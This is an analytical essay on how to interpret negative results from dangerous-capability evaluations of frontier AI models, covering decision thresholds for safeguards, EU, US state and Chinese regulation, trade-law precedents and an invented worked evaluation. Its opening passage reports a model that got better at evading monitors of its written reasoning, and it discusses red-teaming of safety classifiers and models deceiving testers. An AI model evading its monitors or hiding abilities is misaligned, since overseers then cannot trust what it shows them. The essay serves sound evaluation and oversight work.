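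These findings can become outdated quickly. None of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement in July, but GPT-6.2 Astra did in November. Monitoring may not make up for a mistaken finding. Mowshowitz reports from OpenAI's card that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning in some tests.

Once a developer concedes that a model is dangerous without safeguards, its case for release depends on the safeguards, so they need testing too. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's separate biology filters and found that it rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in one layer of protection.

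A report that testers failed to get past the safeguards is also a negative result. Readers should ask how skilled the testers were and how long they tried, as they would for a capability test. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic red-teamed its classifiers and found a few ways around them that might have worked, which it then fixed.

### How small the chance of danger has to be

A developer that cannot rule out danger needs to decide what probability of danger justifies extra safeguards. Let p be the probability, after all the tests, that the model is dangerous. Let C be the loss from unnecessary safeguards, and let M be the loss from missing a danger, which is the harm that safeguards would have prevented minus the loss they would have caused.

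Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the loss from a missed danger, and C the loss from needless safeguards. If the developer releases the model without extra safeguards, its expected loss is p × M. If it adds them, its expected loss from needless safeguards is (1 − p) × C. Going without is the better choice only if p × M is at most (1 − p) × C, which means the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), are at most C/M. If a missed danger is L times as bad as needless safeguards, the odds must be at most 1/L.

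With L = 100, the odds must be at most 1 to 100, which is a probability of just under 1%. The table shows how good a test has to be for a negative result to meet that standard, if harmless models never pass the test.

| L | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Detection probability needed from a 5% starting chance | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | none, no test needed | 60% | 90% |
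| 100 | 0.99% | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 98.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

To show with 95% confidence that a procedure catches at least 96% of capable models, testers would have to run it on 74 independent positive controls without a miss. Taylor and colleagues had two such controls in their study of hidden capabilities. When L is 100, test results alone will rarely justify going without safeguards unless the developer has good reason to start from a low probability.

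L depends on the decision maker's estimate of the stakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $20 million a year. If the model is dangerous and unprotected, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it in an attack that does $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $2 billion a year, and L is about 100. If the chance of such an attack is instead 0.1%, L falls to about 9, and the developer could go without safeguards at a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

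Nobody has good estimates of how often attackers would use such a model, so a developer should try several values of L and see whether the decision changes.

L also depends on whose losses it counts. A developer pays for the computing and loses the customers, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If the company would suffer only a tenth of the damage in this example, its private value of L is about 9 instead of 100. It could then sincerely conclude that a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous needs no safeguards, even though the same calculation for society as a whole would require them.

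The calculation can be done separately for each measure. With the same invented harm of $2 billion, monitoring that costs $2 million and prevents a fifth of the harm is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 0.5%. The $20 million safeguards are worthwhile above 1%, if they prevent nearly all of the harm. Holding the model back at a cost of $1 billion is worthwhile only above 50%. A developer that puts the chance at 3% should monitor and filter, but still release the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did roughly this in 2025, though none of them published such a calculation.

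### The costs of precaution

The most obvious objection to acting on a suspicion is that safeguards also do harm. Very few people who ask about biology want a weapon, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks legitimate users. If 100 out of ten million biology conversations are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will stop 95 malicious conversations and about 50,000 legitimate ones. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's warning that Fable 5's precautions could hinder the model inappropriately.

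Holding a model back for a month of testing also denies its benefits to everyone, including defenders looking for flaws in their own software. If a company rates every new model High because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, readers will learn little from the rating, and they may ignore it when testers do find one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If the precautionary principle requires governments to act against any activity that might cause serious harm, it also forbids many precautions, because they might cause serious harm themselves. For example, a regulator that delays a new drug to guard against side effects leaves patients untreated. Sunstein concluded that this strong form of the principle prohibits every option, including doing nothing. It seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook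 others. The objection could also apply to AI, where blocking questions about viruses might slow work on a vaccine.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel argued that the standard of harm and evidence used to justify a precaution must not also count against it, and that people should prefer the least burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. Suppose the standard is a credible path to an epidemic. Filtering dangerous virology requests from anonymous users probably passes, because researchers with a real need have other ways to get help. A permanent ban on all AI models that understand biology might fail, because it could plausibly leave the world less able to stop a natural epidemic.

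Sunstein's objection has less force against the cost rule, which from the start counts the harm that safeguards cause. It also has little force against paragraph 8(f), which allows governments to respond to uncertainty but doesn't require them to choose the most restrictive response.

Developers can block less legitimate use by relaxing safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of its classifiers and can turn the classifiers back on if it sees misuse. It also reserves Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, for approved users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life-sciences model offered through "trust-based access". In the invented example, the number of legitimate conversations blocked would fall from 50,000 to about 10,000 if vetting restored access for four out of five of the people affected. However, an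 attacker who gets through the vetting faces fewer safeguards.

Developers can also withdraw safeguards, as Anthropic did with most of Fable 5's biology blocks, while nobody can undo an attack. But customers who lose access complain at once, and nobody sees the harm that safeguards prevent, so a company will feel more pressure to loosen safeguards than to keep them. If it states in advance what test result would justify loosening a safeguard, outsiders can check whether it acted on evidence or on complaints.

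## What regulators can require of a negative result

The developers that added safeguards in 2025 without a definite finding of danger acted under their own policies, but several governments now regulate the same tests. None of the rules in the table repeats paragraph 4 or sets a minimum detection probability for a dangerous-capability evaluation. The rules differ mainly in what a developer must show when the evidence is inconclusive.

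| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate with state-of-the-art methods, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, one way to show compliance with Article 55 | Justify the risks as acceptable before release |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of results |
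| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus a filing with a new state office |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025 as a recommended standard | Reach fixed pass rates in tests for unlawful or harmful output |

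### The European Union's duty to justify the risk

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable models and able to spread widely and harm public health, safety or society. Developers must evaluate such models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must assess and mitigate the risks. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

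The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof. This is consistent with the Annex III rule because the presumption rests on the amount of computation, which is evidence about what a model can do.

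"State of the art" is a weak standard because it compares a test with other tests, not with the danger. Even the largest laboratory trial with novices had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer could match the best published trial, find no significant effect, and still know little about whether its model is dangerous. The developer would have met the duty to evaluate, but not necessarily the duty to assess and mitigate the risk.

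Developers may sign the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to demonstrate compliance, but signing is not conclusive evidence of it. A developer that doesn't sign, as Meta declined to in 2025, has to show the European Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

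Signatories agree to release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, they must include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the assessment, including the chance that testers under-elicited the model. Suppose a model scores 40% against a limit of 50%, and better tools have typically added 15 points to the scores of similar models. The developer could not clear the model just because it scored below the limit.

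The Code also covers how testers draw out a model's abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2, which requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and deception by the model. The elicitation must also match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A developer that tested with a plain prompt and a small token budget would break its commitment if likely attackers could draw out more of the model's abilities.

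Signatories may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This makes sense when almost every dangerous model would pass an easy test and the new model fails it. But the exception could undermine the rule if developers judged for themselves what counts as conclusive and had never tried the easy test on a positive control.

Outside evaluators provide another check. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the access they should get, which includes the model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer that relies on the comparison may repeat an error in the earlier model's assessment. If it cannot find evaluators,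 the model goes without outside testing, and under the Annex III rule the developer should not treat that gap as reassuring. It could widen its safety margin in response.

An underpowered negative result should therefore fail to meet the Code's requirements, but the Code sets no minimum for the number of trials or for statistical power. The Commission would have to argue that a particular margin was too small, and the developer could reply that other companies use the same one.

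Recital (g) of the Code does recognise the precautionary principle's role where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment, and concludes that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. This helps them decide what to look for, but not how to interpret a search that found nothing.

Adopting paragraph 4 openly would fill that gap. A developer would have to state the detection probability its conclusion depends on, and whether the conclusion would still hold if that probability were lower. The Commission could not treat a missing estimate as proof that the model is dangerous, but it could still reject the developer's justification, since that is a decision about whether the developer has met its burden.

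Signatories already send the Commission's AI Office part of the necessary paperwork, in a report that justifies their decision to proceed and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a finding like Anthropic's on Mythos 5.1 and new biological weapons, the report should include the expert ratings that would have reversed the finding, though the public may see only a summary.

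### Publication in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires much less proof. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses its models against them. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

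The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. If it ran only ten trials, saw no successes and reported that, it would comply, as long as it had promised no more in its framework. The law does not require the developer to show that the model is safe before release, and the state's Attorney General would have to prove a violation in court.

The law does make a company's promises enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to 299 independent trials and it runs only 50, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But this also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, for example by not specifying sample sizes.

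The ban on misleading statements could achieve more of paragraph 4's purpose. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer whose model failed all 50 trials could truthfully report that result, but saying "The model cannot do this" might mislead, because 50 failures leave open a success rate of up to 5.8%. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to ignore that possibility. If California adopted the Annex III rule, the court would have a standard to apply, under which a developer could not reasonably present a lack of knowledge as an absence of risk.

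The law's definition of catastrophic risk is better than many company practices in one respect. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. This prevents the baseline from rising with each new model.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, the bill's purpose is to produce evidence for later decisions; its supporters did not intend it to settle whether models are safe. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the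 right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

That is a good argument against writing a fixed number of trials into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report how many trials they ran and what those trials could have detected. A reporting requirement would not go out of date as models improve, and without it the published summaries may contain little of the evidence the law is supposed to produce.

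New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in final form in March 2026, follows the same model as California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, and it has the same ban on misleading statements. An underpowered negative result would satisfy New York's law about as easily as California's. The disclosure statement that developers must also renew every two years covers owners, addresses and contacts, not test results.

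The stricter version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required it to keep records detailed enough for others to replicate its tests. The amendment removed both provisions but authorised a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. That office could ask for sample sizes and detection probabilities without a new law.

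Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor checks compliance, so if a company promises 50 trials in its framework, the auditor could confirm that it ran all 50 without asking whether 50 were enough.

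Congress may replace these laws. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws. The burden of proof would matter much more under such a power than it does in California. Inconclusive tests would help a developer if officials had to prove a model unsafe, but would keep the model off the market if the developer had to prove it safe. Either rule is compatible with paragraph 4, because a burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive without implying that the model is safe or unsafe.

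### China's fixed pass rates

Chinese interim measures in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment before launch and to register their algorithms. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, supplies the tests. It is formally a recommendation, but it gives companies and officials a common measure for the assessment.

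The standard gives more specific numbers than the Western rules do. In a manual check, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers have to be acceptable. The standard also calls for the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

These minimums prevent a company from passing with a handful of questions. But a 90% score on 1,000 questions does not show that the true rate of unacceptable answers is below 10%. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would pass about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, the company could allow at most 84 unacceptable answers, not 100.

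A bigger limitation is that the tests deal mostly with unlawful or harmful content, such as incitement, discrimination and violations of privacy, and a refusal counts as a success. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such as the one for gpt-oss, a refusal can hide what the model can do.

China's standards committee has discussed weapons and loss of control in a separate document, version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (September 2025), which is not binding and sets no pass rate for such capabilities. A developer could therefore meet the national standard without any negative result on biological weapons. Under the Annex III rule, neither the developer nor the regulator could cite that pass as a reason to think the model lacks the capability.

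### Provisional measures in trade law

Trade lawyers have long debated when a government must stop relying on incomplete evidence. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as pests, diseases and contaminated food. It normally requires a country to base these rules on a risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a country adopt provisional measures based on the pertinent information it has. The country must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

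The length of that period depends on the case. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against a Japanese requirement to test a pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit. Japan had not reviewed the requirement since the agreement took effect in 1995, although the missing information was relatively easy to collect. In a 2003 case about apples, the Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from uncertainty. Evidence is insufficient if it does not permit an adequate risk assessment. Some remaining doubt after a large body of reliable research does not make the evidence insufficient.

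The panel in EC–Biotech applied these ideas to modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003 that the European Communities had stopped approving new crops in 1999, and that six member states had banned some crops the Communities had already approved. The panel issued its report in September 2006.

The member states defended their bans under Article 5.7 and lost. The Communities' scientific committees had already assessed the crops, and they kept their conclusions after reviewing the member states' objections. The panel concluded from this that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply. The states could have relied on their own risk assessments instead, but none of the documents they submitted was a risk assessment that supported a ban.

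The panel also found that the general halt in approvals had caused undue delay. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe. It accepted that science may be uncertain and still evolving, but found that this alone did not justify postponing a decision. A government could instead grant a time-limited or conditional approval, or refuse for now and reconsider when circumstances changed.

The panel was more favourable to cautious governments on the burden of proof. It treated Article 5.7 as a right rather than an exception, so a complaining country must first show that a provisional measure fails the article's conditions.

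The Protocol played almost no part in the outcome. The European Communities wanted the panel to take it into account when interpreting the WTO agreement, but the panel held that it had to consider only rules binding on all WTO members. The United States had not joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, and Argentina and Canada had signed the Protocol without ratifying it. The panel thought it could consult such a treaty for the ordinary meaning of words, but saw no need to. EC–Biotech is therefore no precedent for or against paragraph 4. The panel also declined to decide whether precaution is a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues argue that it is in their case for a duty to regulate AI.

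Article 12 of the Protocol lets an importing state change a decision at any time in light of new scientific information about possible harm, but the state must give reasons and inform earlier notifiers within 30 days. An exporter can request a review if a change in circumstances may affect the risk assessment or if relevant new information has become available. The importing state must reply with reasons within 90 days.

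Article 12 of the Cartagena Protocol does not oblige the state to look for the missing information. If nobody produces any, a refusal based on scientific uncertainty can stand indefinitely. Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement requires the government that restricts trade to seek the information, so it better protects against a temporary measure becoming permanent.

### Whether an AI measure should expire

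Neither treaty makes a measure lapse on a fixed date, but a regulator could do so for AI. For example, if it orders a developer to keep strict biology filters on a model after an inconclusive evaluation, the order could end after a year unless the regulator renews it.

One reason to give a restriction an expiry date is that regulators have little incentive to reconsider it. Officials who lift a restriction may be blamed for an attack, while few people will notice the research that a needless filter prevented. The European halt in crop approvals lasted about four years. Evidence about AI also changes much faster than evidence about crops. After a year, there may be better tests, and anyone may be able to download models stronger than the restricted one, so the comparison behind the original order may no longer hold.

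The argument against letting an order lapse on a set date is that the danger does not shrink because the date has passed. If an order lapses only because no new evidence has arrived, the law in effect treats a lack of knowledge as an acceptable risk. The Protocol's negotiators refused to treat an importer's silence as consent, which developing countries had objected to because they could struggle to meet deadlines. A small AI regulator could have the same difficulty.

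A deadline can also give a developer a reason not to test. Suppose an order requires filters that cost $20 million a year, and a test good enough to settle the question costs $2 million. If the order expires automatically, the developer can wait it out without paying for a test that might only reveal the capability. If the order lasts until an adequate test clears the model, the test is worth buying when the developer sees more than a 10% chance that it will save a year of filter costs, provided a bad result would not lead to stricter measures.

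Automatic renewal creates the opposite problem, because the regulator can keep the order without arranging a test. Each default gives the side that benefits from it less reason to get a test done. A better rule would assign the consequences of delay to whoever caused it. The order would continue if the developer withheld access or ran a weak test, and lapse if the developer supplied an adequate test and the regulator missed the deadline to respond.

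For this to work, the order has to define an adequate test in advance, including the detection probability the test must reach and the positive controls that would support that figure. Otherwise, the developer could run a test that was almost certain to find nothing and then demand release from the order.

Some gaps in the evidence will remain even after everyone has made a reasonable effort. The harm may be too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect, or there may be too few positive controls. The regulator could renew the same order every year, truthfully reporting each time that nobody has learned more. After one or two renewals, it should have to defend the order on its expected costs and benefits and say how much risk it will accept, rather than call the order a temporary response to missing information.

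Permissions can expire too. If an inconclusive test is too weak to justify a permanent restriction, it can't justify a permanent clearance either. European consents to market modified crops must be renewed after at most ten years. Under the Code of Practice, developers update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Frequent renewals cost money and could become a formality, so a regulator should reserve them for models where a mistake would be serious. Renewals also work only while someone can still withdraw the model, so the regulator has to demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes the weights.

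## A negative result written up and reviewed, with numbers

A developer that has to justify a negative result must use the raw test data to reach a decision, then write a sentence that others can check. The evaluation below and all its figures are invented.

A developer wants to know whether its new model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Its testers take a version trained not to refuse, give it a command line and web access, and let it attempt each of 40 tasks ten times. All 400 attempts fail. The preparation, the attempts and the checking of answers make up one campaign.

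### From 400 failures to a decision

If all 400 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate at 3/400, or 0.75%. But attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason. Based on earlier models, the testers assume a correlation of 0.3 within each task. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which leaves about 108 effective trials and a bound of roughly 2.8%.

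This correction is approximate. With the same correlation, the beta-binomial model that Kaur prefers gives a bound of 1.7%. If the ten attempts at each task always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 7.2%.

These bounds are upper limits on the model's success rate at such tasks under the test conditions. The developer also needs to know how likely the campaign was to expose a capable model. To estimate this, twenty fresh teams run the same procedure on a positive control, an older model known to have the capability. Twelve of them get at least one verified success, so the detection probability, s, is about 0.6.

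Before the test, the developer put the chance that the new model has the capability at 20%, or odds of 0.25. If harmless models never pass, one negative campaign multiplies the odds by 0.4, which lowers them to 0.1, a chance of 9.1%. The developer considers a missed danger 50 times as bad as needless safeguards (L = 50), so it can do without safeguards only if the odds are at most 0.02. The safeguards stay on because the odds are still above that limit.

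Suppose two more teams run campaigns with new tasks and also find nothing. If the three campaigns are independent, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.4³ = 0.016, and the model passes. But three campaigns are enough only if s is at least 57%. If 11 teams had detected the control instead of 12, the odds would be 0.023 and the model would fail.

Twenty control campaigns are too few to settle this. The 95% interval for s runs from about 0.36 to 0.81, and at 0.36 three negative campaigns leave odds of 0.066. The developer could measure s more precisely, but it would need nearly 1,000 control campaigns to show that s is above 0.57 if the true value is 0.6. Testing the new model again would take far fewer campaigns, since six independent negative campaigns would bring the odds to 0.017 even if s were only 0.36.

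If all the teams would miss exactly the same capable models, the odds stay at 0.1 after three campaigns. Suppose instead that the teams share only a partial blind spot, and one capable model in five succeeds only with a tool that no team thought to supply. The control campaigns would not reveal this, because they all used one model that the procedure can detect. Three campaigns would then miss about 25% of capable models and leave odds of 0.063. More campaigns would never bring the odds below 0.05, so the developer would need a different kind of test.

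The starting chance can also change the decision. The table assumes independent campaigns and the same limit of 0.02.

| Starting chance | Odds after one campaign | Odds after three | Odds after three if s is 0.36 | Campaigns needed if s is 0.6 | Campaigns needed if s is 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0.066 | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.400 | 0.064 | 0.262 | 5 | 9 |

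With three negative campaigns and an s of 0.6, the model passes if its starting chance is 20% but fails if it is 25%. Few people could justify choosing one of those figures over the other. The developer should therefore record its starting chance, with reasons, before it sees any results, and show how a higher figure would change the outcome.

### Three ways to word the finding

After the first campaign, the developer might write, "The model lacks the capability." This is an overclaim, because eight of the 20 control campaigns also found nothing, even though the control model has the capability. The sentence treats the testers' lack of knowledge as an absence of risk, which paragraph 4 of Annex III warns against.

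The statement "We cannot rule anything out," which a cautious lawyer might prefer, would omit that the campaign cut the odds by more than half. The developer could have written it before the test, and so could a competitor that had tested nothing. OpenAI's August announcement about critical cyber capabilities was more useful because it at least named the capability.

A calibrated statement is longer:

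> In one campaign, the March version of the model, trained not to refuse, made ten attempts at each of 40 intrusion tasks and completed none. The 95% upper bound on its success rate at such tasks is between 1.7% and 2.8%, depending on how we correct for repeated attempts. The same procedure detected a model known to have the capability in 12 of 20 campaigns (95% interval 36% to 81%). We started from a 20% chance that the March version has the capability and now estimate about 9%, or between 5% and 14% across the detection-rate interval. Our limit is 2%, so the safeguards stay on. The finding covers this version with a command line, web access and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It expires in six months, or sooner if we retrain the model, add tools or publish its weights.

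A critic can dispute any of these figures and work out how the result would change. The decision also holds across the whole interval, since the chance is above 2% even at the most favourable end.

Sometimes evaluators should report that a test was uninformative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring the quality of content moderation, recommends three possible outcomes: a finding, no finding, and an uninformative result. Evaluators should set the boundary between the last two before they extract the data. If only two of the 20 teams had detected the control, a negative campaign would have lowered the chance that the model had the capability from 20% to 18%, and "no capability found" would have sounded far more reassuring than that small drop justified. Setting a minimum detection probability in advance prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that only the unwelcome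 results were uninformative.

### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer can save time by starting with the problems that would make the statistics irrelevant.

1. Would an attacker have to be able to do these tasks? If there is an easier route to the same harm, 400 failures reveal little about the danger.
2. Did the testers use the model that the developer plans to release, or one at least as capable? Did they count refusals as failures?
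3. Could likely attackers get more out of the model? The reviewer should look at partial scores to see whether the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit.
4. Did the developer report every campaign? If it ran four and left out one with a verified success, the other three do not matter.
5. How often did the same procedure detect a model with the capability, and how often did it raise a false alarm on a harmless one?
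6. What could all the campaigns have missed? The reviewer might ask whether the teams shared prompts, tools or a supervisor.
7. Does the decision survive the low end of the interval for s and a higher starting chance?
8. What result would have reversed the conclusion, and when does the conclusion expire?

If the tasks were irrelevant or the testers used the wrong version, the reviewer should set the result aside and go back to the starting chance. The release can still go ahead if the developer has good grounds for a starting chance of 1%, which is already below the 2% limit. If the starting chance is 20%, the developer has to keep the safeguards.

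The reviewer should stop the release if the odds remain above the limit and the developer has no tested safeguard that would reduce the harm enough. In the invented case, the developer could offer the model on its own servers after one negative campaign if its safeguards had held up in testing. It should not publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

### Two reporting templates

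Developers can use existing formats for this information. Kaur's template has 22 fields to complete for each category of harm before a negative result enters a safety case. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting all or most of the rest.

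STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, though its designers think developers could easily extend it to other subjects. It does not fully cover red-teaming or uplift trials, so a developer could score well on STREAM and still say little about the human exercises behind a finding like Anthropic's on CB-2. A developer could also earn full marks by thoroughly describing a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

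| What a reader needs to know | Kaur's template | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| The danger in question | Category of harm and threat | Type of attacker, route of misuse, and limits of the test as a stand-in |
| The counts | Trials, harmful results and attempts per prompt, in a stated unit | Number of test items and of runs |
| Uncertainty | Exact bound, plus one adjusted for correlation | A confidence interval or similar measure |
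| How testers drew out the ability | Type of procedure | Model version, safeguards, prompts, tools, limits on time and tokens |
| Chance of detecting a capable model | Rate on a positive control, and rate of false alarms | Not required |
| Human performance | Not required | Scores, qualifications and working conditions, or a reason for leaving them out |
| What would change the conclusion | Evidence required, given L and the starting odds | Scores that would rule the capability in or out, and results that would have reversed the conclusion |
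| How long the result will hold | Not required | Forecast for the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 for downloadable models |
| Review before release | Not required | Time available and any notable disagreements |

Kaur's template and STREAM work best together. A developer using only Kaur's template could report a precise detection probability without saying which tools the model had. STREAM alone would let the developer describe the tools in detail without showing that the procedure had ever detected anything. Neither requires an expiry date, though STREAM's forecast would help a developer choose one.

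Kaur's fields also make the shortfall in the invented case easy to see. Given the starting odds and L, the model needs a likelihood ratio of 0.08 or less to pass. One negative campaign gives 0.4, which is too high, and three give 0.064, which is low enough. The field for false alarms also matters. If the procedure wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, three negative campaigns would leave odds of 0.022, and the model would narrowly fail.

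Kaur's claim that a laboratory already holds all the data the template needs is optimistic about the positive control. The invented developer ran 20 campaigns on the control for its first campaign on the new model, and few companies will do that in the weeks before a launch. Companies could instead measure s between releases and repeat the measurement when the procedure changes.

### What published reports include

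*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight criteria were each fully met by at least one report, but no report met seven others. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have reversed the conclusion.

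Some of the omissions changed how the scores looked. On a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. When SecureBio required the models to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but readers had no warning that the easier format might hide progress. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

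In Kaur's preliminary review of nine published disclosures, only one harm rate came with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. No disclosure reported how far the trials depended on one another.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 fills many of STREAM's fields. For the RNA task, it gives the number of attempts, the limits on time and tokens, and the two to three hours allowed to the human participants. It also discloses that Anthropic had changed the software for the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but it printed both sets of scores, so readers can judge for themselves. The card also reports that two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while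 a third gave it 0 out of 4.

The card's section on chemical and biological weapons has no positive control, no detection probability and no expiry date for the CB-2 finding. It also doesn't specify which expert ratings would have reversed that finding.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's finding that the model is below CB-2, but the rise in working days is evidence against it. Readers cannot tell how close either figure is to the threshold because they do not know what result Anthropic would have counted as crossing it.

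### What developers may withhold

A developer has good reason to keep some of this information private. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department for an international network of AI evaluators, lists three kinds of material to consider withholding: datasets with dangerous content, lessons from adversarial testing that would help attackers, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. Withholding the questions protects the test, because a model that has already seen the answers may score well without having the skill.

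ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. In the invented case, the public would get the calibrated statement and a harmless sample task. A government institute could also see the 40 tasks, the prompts and the records of the attempts. If an outside team had run the campaign, it would give the developer everything, including any weaknesses the developer needs to fix.

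None of the figures in the calibrated statement, including the number of attempts, the assumed correlation and the value of L, would help someone break into a computer system. A developer that leaves them out needs a reason other than the danger of publishing them. The measures of faster AI research that Anthropic removed from the public version of its August risk report would hardly help anyone build a weapon either, though Anthropic may have commercial or security reasons for keeping them private.

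Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body and includes that body's statement about them in the report. The body should specify what it checked, because "we reviewed the evaluation" adds little. If it writes "we saw the records of all 20 control campaigns and confirmed 12 detections", a reader can rely on the figure without seeing the prompts. If the developer withholds the control results and no independent body has confirmed them, a reader has no measured value of s and should try several, including low ones.
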